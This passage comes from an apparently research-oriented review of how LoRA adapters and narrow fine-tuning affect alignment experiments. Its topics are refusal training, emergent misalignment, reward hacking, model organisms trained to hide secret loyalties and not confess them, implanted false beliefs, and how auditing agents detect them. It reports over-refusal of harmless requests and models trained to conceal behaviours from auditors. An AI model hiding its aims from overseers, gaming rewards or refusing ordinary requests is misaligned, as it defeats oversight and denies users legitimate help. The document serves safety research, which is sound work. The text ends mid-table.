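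One training run on a maths dataset used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most 320,000 bits of information to learn, one per answer. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters, so capacity shouldn't be a constraint.

Two outside tests support the result at small scale. mlsquare found that a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning over 50 updates on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for users of its training software, shows that the reward curves for LoRA and full fine-tuning match over 500 updates on a 3-billion-parameter model.

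The argument shows that an adapter can store what a model learns from the rewards. It doesn't show which solution training will produce when several earn the same reward, as the charter and profit motives did in Dispatch. An adapter and full fine-tuning could reach the same reward there and still produce models with different motives.

### Equal scores from different weight changes

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for such hidden differences in models that had learned their tasks equally well. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

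W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures the input along one direction, vᵢ, and produces output along one direction, uᵢ. The singular value σᵢ gives the term's strength. The researchers compared the strongest output directions after fine-tuning with those of the original matrix.

Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the existing directions, while LoRA added strong new ones that resembled none of the originals. Shuttleworth and colleagues call a new direction an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to every original direction falls below a set threshold. Intruder dimensions appeared in a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model at ranks up to at least 256. At rank 2,048, the version trained on maths had none and looked much like the fully fine-tuned model.

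Intruders contributed to forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before fine-tuning. When the researchers weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix of a maths-trained model to 30% of its size, accuracy on the maths task fell by only 0.1%, while the forgetting caused by fine-tuning fell by 33%. When they weakened ordinary directions of similar strength instead, forgetting increased.

Despite the intruders, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, but this depended on the settings. In RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, LoRA with a high learning rate forgot more than full fine-tuning, and task accuracy did not reveal the difference. Fixing α at 8 also produced more intruders and more forgetting than setting it to twice the rank, again with equal task scores. A team that tunes its adapter only for task performance may therefore pick settings with unusual side effects.

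The differences matter little if an experiment has one training stage and only tests whether the model learned the target behaviour. They matter more if it also tests anything outside the training task or has several training stages. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. The LoRA models lost their earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned one, and lower ranks did worse. An alignment team that used a new adapter for midtraining, SFT and RL in turn would be running a similar sequence. If the midtrained behaviour faded, repeated merging could be the cause, and full training might have preserved it.

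Repeated adapters don't always do damage on this scale. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model in three rounds to refuse harmful requests, using a new group of jailbreaks each time. The share of successful jailbreaks on one benchmark fell from 40% to 15%, and general knowledge scores dropped by only 0.6 points. However, the rounds all taught the same behaviour, whereas RoBERTa's six tasks were unrelated. The researchers also measured general ability rather than how well the model retained the earlier rounds.

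Mou and colleagues also found that LoRA's changes were nearly orthogonal to the model's existing directions, but they think this is why the model keeps its abilities. Both teams saw LoRA add unfamiliar directions and usually forget less than full fine-tuning. They disagree about whether the new directions protect the model or cause the forgetting that remains. Only Shuttleworth and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the size of the directions.

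### Refusal training

Mou and colleagues compared the two methods by fine-tuning three models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks that worked on the WildJailbreak benchmark and the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Jailbreaks, before | Jailbreaks, full | Jailbreaks, LoRA | MMLU, before | MMLU, full | MMLU, LoRA |
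|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1 | 0.1 | 7.8 | 70.4 | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 54.5 | 9.3 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.7 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 56.8 | 6.3 | 53.4 |

LoRA reproduced 81% to 98% of the safety gain from full fine-tuning, depending on the model, but almost none of the drop in MMLU scores. Two of the fully fine-tuned models scored far below the 25% expected from guessing, apparently because they had begun to refuse ordinary questions. A researcher with only the adapter results would have reported a large safety gain with little loss in MMLU performance.

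No developer would release those two models. In practice, developers mix general examples into safety training, and Mou and colleagues also tried this with full fine-tuning. Knowledge scores recovered, but between 15% and 29% of the jailbreaks now worked. An adapter trained only on safety data therefore overstates the safety gain if it is used as a stand-in for this mixed run. The researchers didn't train adapters on the mixed data in this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the training method and how much from the data.

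How closely an adapter matches full fine-tuning can also depend on the training objective. When Mou and colleagues used DPO on safety data, adapters achieved only 29% to 60% of the reduction in jailbreaks that full fine-tuning did. Comparing SFT with DPO using adapters would therefore exaggerate the advantage of SFT. However, the DPO adapters' smaller reduction could also be due to a learning rate that was too low for them.

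Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, used a more elaborate method and found closer agreement between adapters and full fine-tuning. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that refusal depends on, removed it, and trained the model to refuse without it. They repeated this for up to ten rounds, which gave the model several independent ways to refuse. Their adapters were rank 128 and trained about 5% as many parameters as the model contains.

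| Model | Harmless requests answered, full | Harmless requests answered, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.2% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.1% | 94.4% |

Jailbreak success rates and general ability scores differed by no more than about 0.6 points between the methods. But the fully fine-tuned Gemma model refused 13.9% of harmless requests, compared with 5.6% for the adapter version. The evidence for that gap is weaker than it looks. The full fine-tuning figure is the average from two tests, in which the model accepted 96.2% of 1,000 everyday requests and 76.0% of 50 harmless requests worded to resemble harmful ones. Each of those 50 requests changes the average by one point, so six to eight of them probably account for most of the 8.3-point gap, and two could account for the 2-point gap for Llama.

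Still, the result points in the same direction as what Mou and colleagues found on a larger scale. Adapters seem to be a fair way to check whether refusal training works, but it seems risky to rely on them to check whether it makes a model refuse too much.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a demanding test for adapters because it is a side effect of training that the training-task loss doesn't measure.

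Both low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning can produce emergent misalignment, though Turner and colleagues got lower rates from a rank-1 adapter (at most 21.5%) than from full fine-tuning (up to 36%). That gap doesn't isolate the effect of rank. A rank-1 set-up of this kind, which *An Emergent Mirage* also uses, adapts a single matrix and compensates with a scaling factor α of 256. The rank-32 set-up in *An Emergent Mirage* adapts all the target matrices with an α of 64, so the two set-ups differ in layers and step size as well as rank.

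Cundy, a researcher at the non-profit FAR.AI, varied the rank more systematically in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025). Cundy suspected that adapters might cause the broad misalignment. Writing insecure code requires new, specific habits. If the adapter has little room for these, it may be easier for training to strengthen something the model already has, such as a general tendency to act like a malicious character. Misalignment should then be greatest at middling ranks, because a very small adapter could hardly change the model and a very large one would have room to learn the coding habit without the general tendency.

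Cundy trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on insecure code at 18 adapter ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds for each. Loss on unseen insecure code fell steadily as the rank rose. Misalignment on unrelated questions started low, peaked at a rank of around 50 and then declined. A researcher therefore could not have predicted the amount of misalignment by choosing the rank with the best task loss, or by assuming that more capacity always means more misalignment.

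The evidence for the peak is weak, as Cundy acknowledges. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of those came from two questions. Misalignment was also statistically significant at high ranks, where it should have largely disappeared under the theory. Models with lower loss also tended to answer in code, which the judge often marked as incoherent, so those answers couldn't count as misaligned. Above rank 192, the base model fit in memory only when compressed to four bits per weight, and full fine-tuning didn't fit at all.

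The learning rate may be a further problem. Drake and Eberstadt note that the original insecure-code experiment, whose code Cundy reused, used rank-stabilised LoRA. If Cundy kept that setting with a fixed α and learning rate, the expected first step was 16 times as large at rank 512 as at rank 2, so the curve reflects step size as well as capacity. By the rule in the *LoRA Primer*, even rank 2 had more than enough capacity. It has about 17 million trainable parameters on a model this size, while 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each would come to 3 million tokens.

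Drake and Eberstadt made the comparison with full fine-tuning that Cundy couldn't. They trained the general-purpose version of the same 32-billion-parameter model on 6,000 insecure-code examples, using the same starting weights and prompt format for both methods. The model trained with a low-rank adapter (LoRA) gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, and the fully fine-tuned model did so 0.3% of the time. With 800 answers sampled per model, that is about 27 misaligned answers against 2, a difference too large to be explained by chance in sampling the answers.

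The stated learning rates were 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning, whereas the tenfold rule recommends 0.0002 for LoRA. The gap was smaller in practice because the rank-32 adapters used rank-stabilised scaling with an α of 64, which multiplied BA by 64/√32, or 11.3. In the set-up that Schulman and colleagues used, the multiplier at that rank would be 1. The early updates were therefore about as large as a learning rate of 0.00011 would produce there, a little over half the recommended rate. Slow adapter training is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because the adapter produced more of the effect.

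They also measured a persona direction, the average difference in a model's internal activity between misaligned and aligned answers, and compared it with the direction in which fine-tuning had moved the model. The cosine similarity was +0.17 for a rank-1 adapter and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. Both values are small but opposite in sign, and no LoRA rank they tried produced a negative value. On this data, raising the rank didn't make the adapter reproduce full fine-tuning well.

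The result depends heavily on the training data. When Drake and Eberstadt used bad medical advice, full fine-tuning made about 22% to 24% of answers misaligned. They suggest that insecure code is so different from ordinary conversation that a model with enough capacity can learn it separately, while bad advice is already close to the behaviour that the test measures. However, they also cite work by Wang and colleagues in which full fine-tuning of GPT-4o on incorrect code caused emergent misalignment, provided that about three-quarters of the code was bad. The contrast may therefore be specific to Qwen2.5 or to the training settings. Some of the results come from one seed, and because emergent misalignment can set in abruptly, stopping training at a different point might also change the gap.

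If the contrast holds, it affects research on preventing emergent misalignment. One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts openly ask for the bad behaviour so that the model doesn't treat it as part of its character. Drake and Eberstadt report that it cut misalignment from 4.75% to zero in adapter training on insecure code. Full fine-tuning on the same data produced only 0.3% misalignment without the prompting. A team that tested the remedy with adapters would correctly find that it works, but the problem would barely exist in the full run.

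Another remedy is to train the model so that it doesn't move along the persona direction. This reduced emergent misalignment in insecure-code tests with an adapter. But with full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, steering the model away from that direction during training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 50%, with an increase in all three seeds. The two tests differ in data, training method and how the researchers blocked the direction, so the adapter may not explain the opposite results. Still, success with an adapter on insecure code is poor evidence that the remedy will work elsewhere.

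### Documents and rewarded misbehaviour

The comparisons above cover training on example answers, on preference pairs and with rewards for correct maths. None covers training on synthetic documents or with rewards that encourage misbehaviour, so the case for adapters in those two kinds of experiment is indirect.

For documents, the first concern is capacity, since the model has to learn to predict every token. The rule in the *LoRA Primer* gives these minimum ranks for an 8-billion-weight model:

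| Training data | Tokens | Minimum rank |
|---|---|---|
| Model spec documents (Li and colleagues) | 41 million | 15 |
| Charter documents with replay (Baines and colleagues) | 380 million | 139 |
| Continued pretraining with replay (Tice and colleagues) | 1 billion | 366 |

Larger models need lower ranks, because their matrices are bigger. The rule may also be too strict here, because it counts every token as new information, while thousands of synthetic documents about one charter repeat the same few rules in different words. An adapter might learn the charter's rules and miss only the details of the wording. Replay data is much less repetitive, though.

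Even an adapter with enough capacity to learn the documents might not change behaviour in the same way as full fine-tuning. Training on these documents usually aims for broad generalisation, from a description of a character to actions in situations the documents never mention. In training on insecure code, LoRA and full fine-tuning differed most in this kind of generalisation from narrow data. If limited capacity pushes the model towards broad changes of character, the adapter could make document training look more powerful than it is.

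Based on the information argument, even a rank-1 adapter may be able to learn to exploit a flawed reward in RL. Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning will probably produce similar rates of reward hacking on the training tasks. Whether the model then becomes dishonest in conversation depends on how far the behaviour spreads beyond those tasks, which maths accuracy doesn't measure.

A team can check its own case with a model small enough to fully fine-tune. It would train a treated model and a control with full fine-tuning, a rank-16 adapter and a rank-256 adapter, for a total of six runs per seed. Each method needs its own learning-rate search, preferably on the control data so that the team doesn't tune towards the effect it hopes to find. The comparison is fairest between models with the same loss on the training task, because one method may learn more than another in the same number of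 updates. If the team can't do even one full fine-tuning run, comparing the two adapter ranks is still useful. A large difference between their effects would show that the result depends on the adapter's settings, though agreement wouldn't prove that full fine-tuning gives the same result.

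## What unwanted marks does a small fine-tuning run leave on a model?

A short fine-tuning run on a narrow dataset can change a model in ways beyond the intended behaviour. The model may get worse at unrelated tasks, such as following instructions. It may also show traces of its training data, for example by bringing up the training topic in conversations about something else. Both adapters and full fine-tuning can leave these marks.

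Unwanted marks matter most in work with model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a flaw so they can study it. Suppose a team gives a model a secret loyalty, then tests whether an auditing method can find it. If the model keeps mentioning its training documents, the method may succeed for a reason that wouldn't apply to a model whose loyalty arose in ordinary training.

Damage can also distort tests of alignment interventions. The usual score for emergent misalignment counts only coherent answers, so a fine-tune that turns bad answers into gibberish lowers the score without making the model better aligned.

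### Damage to other abilities

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), an informal note on two to three weeks of exploratory work, reports tests on three collections of fine-tuned models. In the first, adapters give models a personality, such as poetic or loving. In the second, from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), adapters give models a hidden behaviour, such as a secret loyalty or a habit of deferring to users who are wrong. The third consists of models with emergent misalignment.

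The team compared each model with the one it was made from, using standard tests of general knowledge, instruction following and refusal of harmless requests. They added two less common measures. Preference coherence, scored from 0 to 1, measures how consistent a model's choices are. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The team measured it on a million tokens of web text.

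Almost every fine-tuned model had much less coherent preferences than its original model. Most kept their general knowledge but became worse at following instructions and predicting web text. None stayed close to its original on every measure.

Fine-tuning also disrupted how one model writes out its reasoning. Qwen3-14B normally puts its reasoning in a marked block before it answers. The AuditBench version that defers to users did this correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. Sometimes it put stray tokens in the block, and sometimes it left out the markers. It still seemed to reason effectively when the researchers forced it to use a block, so it had probably lost the habit of using one more than the ability to reason.

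A member of the AuditBench team replied that they had deliberately trained these models without reasoning, because it is harder to stop a model from revealing its secret when it reasons aloud. They used a new chat template with no thinking markers, which probably explains the drop. They made little use of the Qwen models, and their main results come from Llama 3.3 70B.

If that explanation is right, the training format caused the problem, not the narrow subject matter, and anyone who fine-tunes a reasoning model on answers without reasoning takes the same risk. Another commenter reported that full fine-tuning of this kind made Qwen3-32B lose its reasoning ability completely, but that with LoRA the model sometimes reasoned strangely and sometimes came out normal.

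A third commenter thought the preference result might be real but found the other evidence weak. Perplexity on web text is a poor measure of a model trained to chat. General knowledge fell significantly only in models with traits such as poetry, flattery or humour, which might not answer exam questions plainly anyway. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that such models follow precise instructions less well. The commenter concluded that these changes matter little for research on extreme characters or emergent misalignment, but do matter for testing whether an auditor can find a hidden behaviour.

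This objection is convincing for the personality models, but less so for a model with a secret loyalty, which should behave normally on most requests.

### Leaked training text

Arcadia Alignment has stronger evidence about leaks. Sheshadri and colleagues had installed each hidden behaviour in two ways. Some models learned it from 6,000 chat transcripts, half of them ordinary conversations. Others learned it from 40,000 synthetic documents about tests of PRISM-4, a fictional AI system made by a fictional company, Nexus Research. When researchers use the models, they tell each one in a system prompt that it is PRISM-4.

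Arcadia Alignment ran the document-trained Qwen models without this system prompt and found references to PRISM-4 or Nexus in 15.2% of 18,584 completions. For example, when asked what had inspired an author to write a book, one model credited the social dynamics around PRISM-4. In a sample of 300 such leaks, 41% were unrelated to what the model had been asked, and about half of those also described the model's hidden behaviour as documented fact. If the sample is representative, about 3% of all completions revealed the hidden behaviour in response to an unrelated prompt. Removing the system prompt is a fair test because AuditBench also lets its auditors choose the system prompt.

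A small team of independent researchers replied that they had found similar leaks in many public model organisms outside AuditBench. Their method generates many completions and ranks them by the gap between a trusted model's perplexity and the organism's. A large gap means the text is unlikely under the trusted model but likely under the organism, as memorised training text would be. For many organisms, completions that revealed the implanted behaviour often ranked in the top 10 or top 100, and some were verbatim training samples. The team also reported that an auditing agent given these completions found AuditBench's hidden behaviours 73% of the time, more than with any other tool tested so far, though they were still finalising the manuscript with this result.

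AuditBench's results show how much the training method can affect a test of auditing tools. After installing each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to confess to it. They trained one version using SFT on answers with the confessions removed, and another using KTO, which also trains on the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. An AI agent then questioned each model using various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

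Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on document-trained models with the SFT version, but only 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO. A tool that has the model continue raw text raised success on the first group to 86.6%, probably because those models had learned their behaviour from raw text.

Tools that examine a model's internal activity raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with SFT, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models trained with KTO. A team that had used only the easier SFT models would have reported that its tools helped. But the harder KTO models aren't necessarily more realistic, because nobody knows which kind best resembles a future model that hides its aims.

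### Traces in internal activity

A narrowly fine-tuned model can reveal its training topic even while it processes unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave the same 10,000 pieces of web text to a fine-tuned model and its original. They recorded the activations, the numbers that a layer passes to the next, halfway through each model. For each of the first five token positions, they then calculated the average difference:

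δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original)

where h is the list of activations at that position. If fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles its training topic, δ should contain little about that topic, because the web text wasn't chosen to match it.

They read δ in two ways. One method converts it into a list of related tokens. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data. The other method adds a multiple of δ to the model's activations as it writes, which exaggerates the changes from fine-tuning. One model had learned false facts about baking from synthetic documents. When steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about baking a cake.

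They then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned. With up to five queries to the models, it identified the general aim for 91% of them. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 queries.

To find out why the traces appear, the researchers replaced the part of the tuned model's activations that lies along δ with the original model's:

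h_new = h_tuned + P(h_original − h_tuned), where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

This made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary web text, and the result for the third was unclear. Minder and colleagues conclude that the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training document was about the same subject, so the model could reduce its loss by always leaning towards that subject.

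Ordinary chat training left no clear trace of this kind in three models. That comparison is less direct, because the researchers didn't have the real chat data and "chat" is a much vaguer topic than cake baking. When they compared narrowly tuned chat models with the base models from before chat training, an agent could identify the narrow topic about as well, although the difference now included all of the developer's post-training. Narrow fine-tuning therefore seems to leave an unusually strong trace, and an interpretability method that works on such a model may fail on one with more varied training.

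Switching from an adapter to full fine-tuning doesn't help. In a test on three small models, full fine-tuning left slightly stronger traces than LoRA.

### Do models believe what the documents teach?

A model can repeat an implanted fact without using it elsewhere or defending it when challenged. A short run that produces only this shallow learning is a poor substitute for training that would make the model treat the fact as true.

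In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they trained a rank-64 adapter on 40,000 synthetic documents about it, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

The researchers tested whether the model used what it had been taught in tasks that didn't mention the fact. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also pressured the model by telling it that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, and by having another model argue against the fact over four turns.

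The model used most of the facts in indirectly related tasks and often defended them in debate. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. By contrast, when the researchers only stated a fact in the system prompt, the model used it in tasks but often abandoned it under pressure. Belief in obvious falsehoods was fragile even after document training. The model trained on the inverse cube law applied it to physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

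The evidence from activations was more mixed. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts into Llama 3.1 8B and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to separate false statements from true ones. The probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, including some that the 70-billion-parameter model had behaved as if it believed, but it could not distinguish the most plausible ones from genuine knowledge.

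A probe that picks out implanted false facts may be detecting something about the synthetic documents rather than the model's disbelief. Including implanted true facts in the probe's training data helps to rule this out, because they came from the same kind of documents. When Slocum and colleagues left the true facts out, the probe found some of the false facts more easily, so part of what it detected was probably a mark of the training method.

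Models fine-tuned without ordinary web text in the training mix also brought up implanted facts when answering only distantly related questions. Some could name the implanted fact when told that they had recently learned something false, but they named it about as often when told that they had learned something true. They named the fact because it was prominent, and showed no sign of knowing it was false.

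A faster alternative is to train one model to accept whatever facts appear in its prompt, so that a new fact needs no new training run. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that this works better than prompting an ordinary model. But under push-back in longer conversations, models gave up these beliefs more readily than beliefs from separate document training.

### Remedies and their cost

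The best-supported remedy is to mix in replay data. Minder and colleagues added different amounts of ordinary web text to a fixed set of 40,000 synthetic documents. Adding one web page for every ten documents weakened the traces significantly. With as many web pages as documents, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general topic.

However, replay can weaken the intended effect. Replaying one page per ten documents removed the readable traces from Llama 3.2 1B, but it also reduced the model's belief in the false facts. Belief fell much less in the two other small models. Slocum and colleagues found that adding an equal amount of web text had little effect on belief in their 70-billion-parameter model.

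Replay worked less well for emergent misalignment. Mixing ordinary chats into the harmful data didn't remove all the traces, and an agent could still use the remaining ones to outperform an agent that only chatted with the model. The models also stayed misaligned, so their bad behaviour wasn't caused only by a lack of ordinary examples in the training data.

Replay text doesn't have to be generated, so it mainly adds training time. If web pages and synthetic documents are equally long, mixing in one page per document doubles the time the training step takes. In the five-hour version of the invented experiment, that adds one hour, while one page per ten documents adds six minutes. Training on fewer synthetic documents would save time and weaken the traces, but it also weakens the model's belief in what the documents say.

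Slocum and colleagues further reduced unwanted mentions by putting the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document and not training the model to predict the tag. This adds almost no time. The model learns to produce such documents after the tag and is less likely to bring up their contents without it. This may hide a trace more than remove it, so it makes sense to check the model's activations as well.

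More varied documents mainly help the model learn better. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but generated them from a larger number of different prompts. The model's answers to direct questions hardly changed, but it became much better at applying the taught fact elsewhere. A team that used near-identical documents and tested only indirect effects could therefore get a false negative. Variety is less likely to remove the traces of fine-tuning, because the documents still share a subject.

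Generating 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each cost roughly $16 or $80 per fact, depending on the model that wrote them. More varied prompts take some preparation but don't require more documents. Slocum and colleagues also had a model criticise and revise each document once, which strengthened the fine-tuned model's belief in the fact, but a second revision didn't help. If revision takes as long as writing, one round would double the two-hour data step in the five-hour example, unless the team can send more requests at once.

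For plausible facts, a team can save time by generating fewer documents and repeating them. Training on 2,000 documents for as many updates as the original run on 40,000 documents worked about as well. For one obvious falsehood, though, belief fell from 80% to 50%. Repetition might also make leaks worse, since models tend to memorise text they see many times.

Asking a fine-tuned model whether it had any surprising beliefs often exposed the implanted fact, probably because words such as "surprising" were far more common in the synthetic training documents than in ordinary web text. Telling the model that writes the documents to avoid such words takes almost no time.

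Testing a model's unrelated abilities can show that a result is unreliable, though it doesn't repair the model. Arcadia Alignment's results suggest that testing only general knowledge is too narrow, because many models kept their knowledge while getting worse at following instructions. For a reasoning model, the team should also check that the model still uses its thinking format. With enough hardware, these tests can run alongside the main evaluation and add little calendar time. Passing them doesn't guarantee that a model is natural, and Arcadia Alignment warns against training models just to score well on them.

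Leaks are easy to check for if the training documents contain invented names. The team generates answers to unrelated prompts and searches them for the names. If 1% of independent answers contain a leak, a sample of 400 has about a 98% chance of including at least one. Finding no names doesn't rule out subtler traces, such as a change of tone or a preference for the training topic.

Researchers can separate the intended effect from the side effects of fine-tuning itself by using a control fine-tuned on neutral data but otherwise identical, as Baines and colleagues did. In an invented example, the original model follows 80% of instructions, the neutral control 74% and the treated model 72%. The treated model is 8 points below the original, but 6 of those points come from fine-tuning in general. Arcadia Alignment compared its models only with their originals, so its results can't separate the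 two.

The evidence for neutral controls is mostly indirect. The probe experiment used implanted true facts for a similar purpose, but neither it nor the work of Baines and colleagues measured how well a neutral control accounts for damage in a model organism.

Using a model fine-tuned on neutral documents as the control, instead of the untouched model, adds a training run and an evaluation. On a single set of GPUs, these would add three hours to the five-hour example, plus time to write the documents.

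A neutral control, such as a model fine-tuned on harmless gardening articles, is especially useful for testing an auditing method. If the method also indicates a hidden flaw in the control, it may be detecting narrow fine-tuning instead of misalignment.

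## Do results from one small, fixed base model hold for other models?

A team with many ideas to test usually tests them all on one base model. If one dataset then beats another, a better starting model can't be the reason. The datasets can also share one control run, so testing ten of them takes 11 runs. Testing each on a different model would take 20, and the ten effects still wouldn't be comparable.

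Every conclusion drawn from one fixed base model depends on that model's training data, size and age. Brazilek and Tidmarsh, for example, trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-weight model from 2024, and found that 5,000 instruction examples erased the effect of their documents about compassion. The effect may fade faster or slower in other models. Age matters partly because, as they point out, a model's default assistant character increasingly reflects pretraining text in which people describe their chats with AI systems. An older base model was trained on less of that text.

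### A null result that depended on size

Results from one small, fixed model can be misleading. The fictional charter had no effect on the 4-billion-weight model's decisions, whether Baines and colleagues midtrained it on 1, 5 or 50 million tokens of charter documents. The models with 12, 27 and about 110 billion weights all responded. A team with only the smallest model might have increased the training data fifty-fold, still seen no effect and confidently dropped the idea.

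Nobody has tested why the small model failed. The charter's series of qualification tests and tie-breakers may simply have been too hard for it. If so, the null result reflects the model's limited ability more than midtraining's effect on its motives. A team can check this by fine-tuning the small model directly on decisions that only the charter explains. If the model still can't follow the charter, it isn't suitable for the experiment.

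The same small model can also show a strong effect for one behaviour and none for another. In the Python 4 experiment, Baines and colleagues gave each of three models 40 million tokens about the invented language. The table shows how often each model used four of the language's rules before any fine-tuning on code. Models that weren't given the documents almost never used these rules.

| Rule | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B | GLM-4.5-Air (110B) |
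|---|---|---|---|
| A negative index leaves an item out | 5% | 23% | 27% |
| AND and OR in capitals | 9% | 23% | 35% |
| A built-in operator multiplies matrices | 63% | 84% | 50% |
| Separators in large numbers | 79% | 66% | 51% |
| All four together | 39% | 49% | 41% |

A team that tested only the negative-index rule on the 12-billion-weight model would have concluded that the documents did almost nothing. If it had tested only the rule about large numbers, it would have concluded that they worked very well and that larger models learn less from them. Neither pattern is visible in the combined rate. Each model had only one midtraining seed, and the largest comes from a different developer, so its lower scores on some rules may not be due to its size.

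### The same experiment on six models

Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six models: Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Qwen, Mistral Nemo and Granite. In this experiment, documents attributed a taste in cheese to a liking for either affordable things or American things.

They wanted to separate two ways in which the documents could work. Documents about an AI system that likes American things might make a model more pro-American by themselves. The more interesting possibility, and the reason for doing this kind of midtraining, is that the documents change what the model learns from the later cheese examples. To isolate the latter, they trained each model with and without the documents, and with and without the cheese examples, then calculated an interaction term:

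I = (T_both − T_cheese) − (T_documents − T_neither)

T is the model's score for the trait, such as favouring American things. The first bracket is the documents' effect when the cheese examples follow, and the second is their effect without the examples. If the documents add 10 points in both cases, I is zero, because the cheese examples didn't change the documents' effect. If the documents add 12 points with the examples and 2 without, I is 10.

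| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Six of the 12 interactions are significantly positive, a seventh (Gemma on America) is marginal, and the other five can't be distinguished from zero. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent. Llama had the largest America effect but no affordability effect, and Mistral Nemo had the reverse. A team would have reported that the method works for both traits if it had tested only Granite, and for neither if it had tested only Qwen.

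The significance tests cover only the uncertainty from the test itself, with one training seed per model, so they don't show whether a seventh model would respond. Treating the six models as a random sample of possible models gives a rough estimate. The average interaction is 0.054 for affordability (95% interval −0.05 to 0.15) and 0.065 for America (95% interval 0.01 to 0.12), which suggests that only the America effect is likely to be positive in models generally. However, the six models aren't a random sample, and some of the variation between them may be seed noise.

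The interaction can also be positive when the cheese examples make a model less pro-American. The OLMo model with the America documents scored lower with the cheese examples than without them. The interaction was still +0.092, so the cheese examples must have lowered the score even more in the model without the documents.

The reproduction isn't exact, because some of the original data and scoring code wasn't public and the models always gave their most likely answer instead of a randomly sampled one. These differences might explain some of the weaker results, but they applied to all six models, so they don't easily explain why the results differ between models.

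### Two generations of the same size

Models of the same size from the same developer can still respond differently. In the email-agent experiment by Li and colleagues, the documents helped Qwen2.5-32B far more than its successor, Qwen3-32B. Baines and colleagues re-evaluated the released models and found an even larger difference. Adding the documents to the fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 48% to 3% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 14% to 11% in Qwen3-32B.

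The documents helped Qwen3 less than Qwen2.5, partly because fine-tuning alone had already achieved most of the possible improvement in Qwen3. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because the documents divided the odds of misbehaviour by only 1.4 in Qwen3, compared with 27 in Qwen2.5.

This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the two generations differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Still, if a team keeps the same base model for years because all its controls and tests are built around it, an intervention that looks essential on that model may be nearly redundant on its replacement.

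### Emergent misalignment across sizes and families

Turner and colleagues fine-tuned nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance. Each dataset caused emergent misalignment in every model. Depending on the dataset, a 1-billion-parameter Llama gave misaligned answers up to 9% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen gave them 18% to 39% of the time. Across all nine models, though, the rate of misaligned answers was only weakly related to size.

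The difference between families was clearer, with Gemma less misaligned on all three datasets. With full fine-tuning, a 14-billion-weight Qwen reached 36% misalignment after one pass through the data, while a 12-billion-weight Gemma needed three passes to reach 10%. A team that worked only with Gemma could have mistaken emergent misalignment for a minor problem.

The results for model size are different with insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used LoRA to train 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion weights, each on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They had each model complete 240 neutral sentence openings and scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table covers the five models with a significant difference on at least one of two seeds, and shows how many points lower the insecure-code version scored.

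| Model | Weights | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
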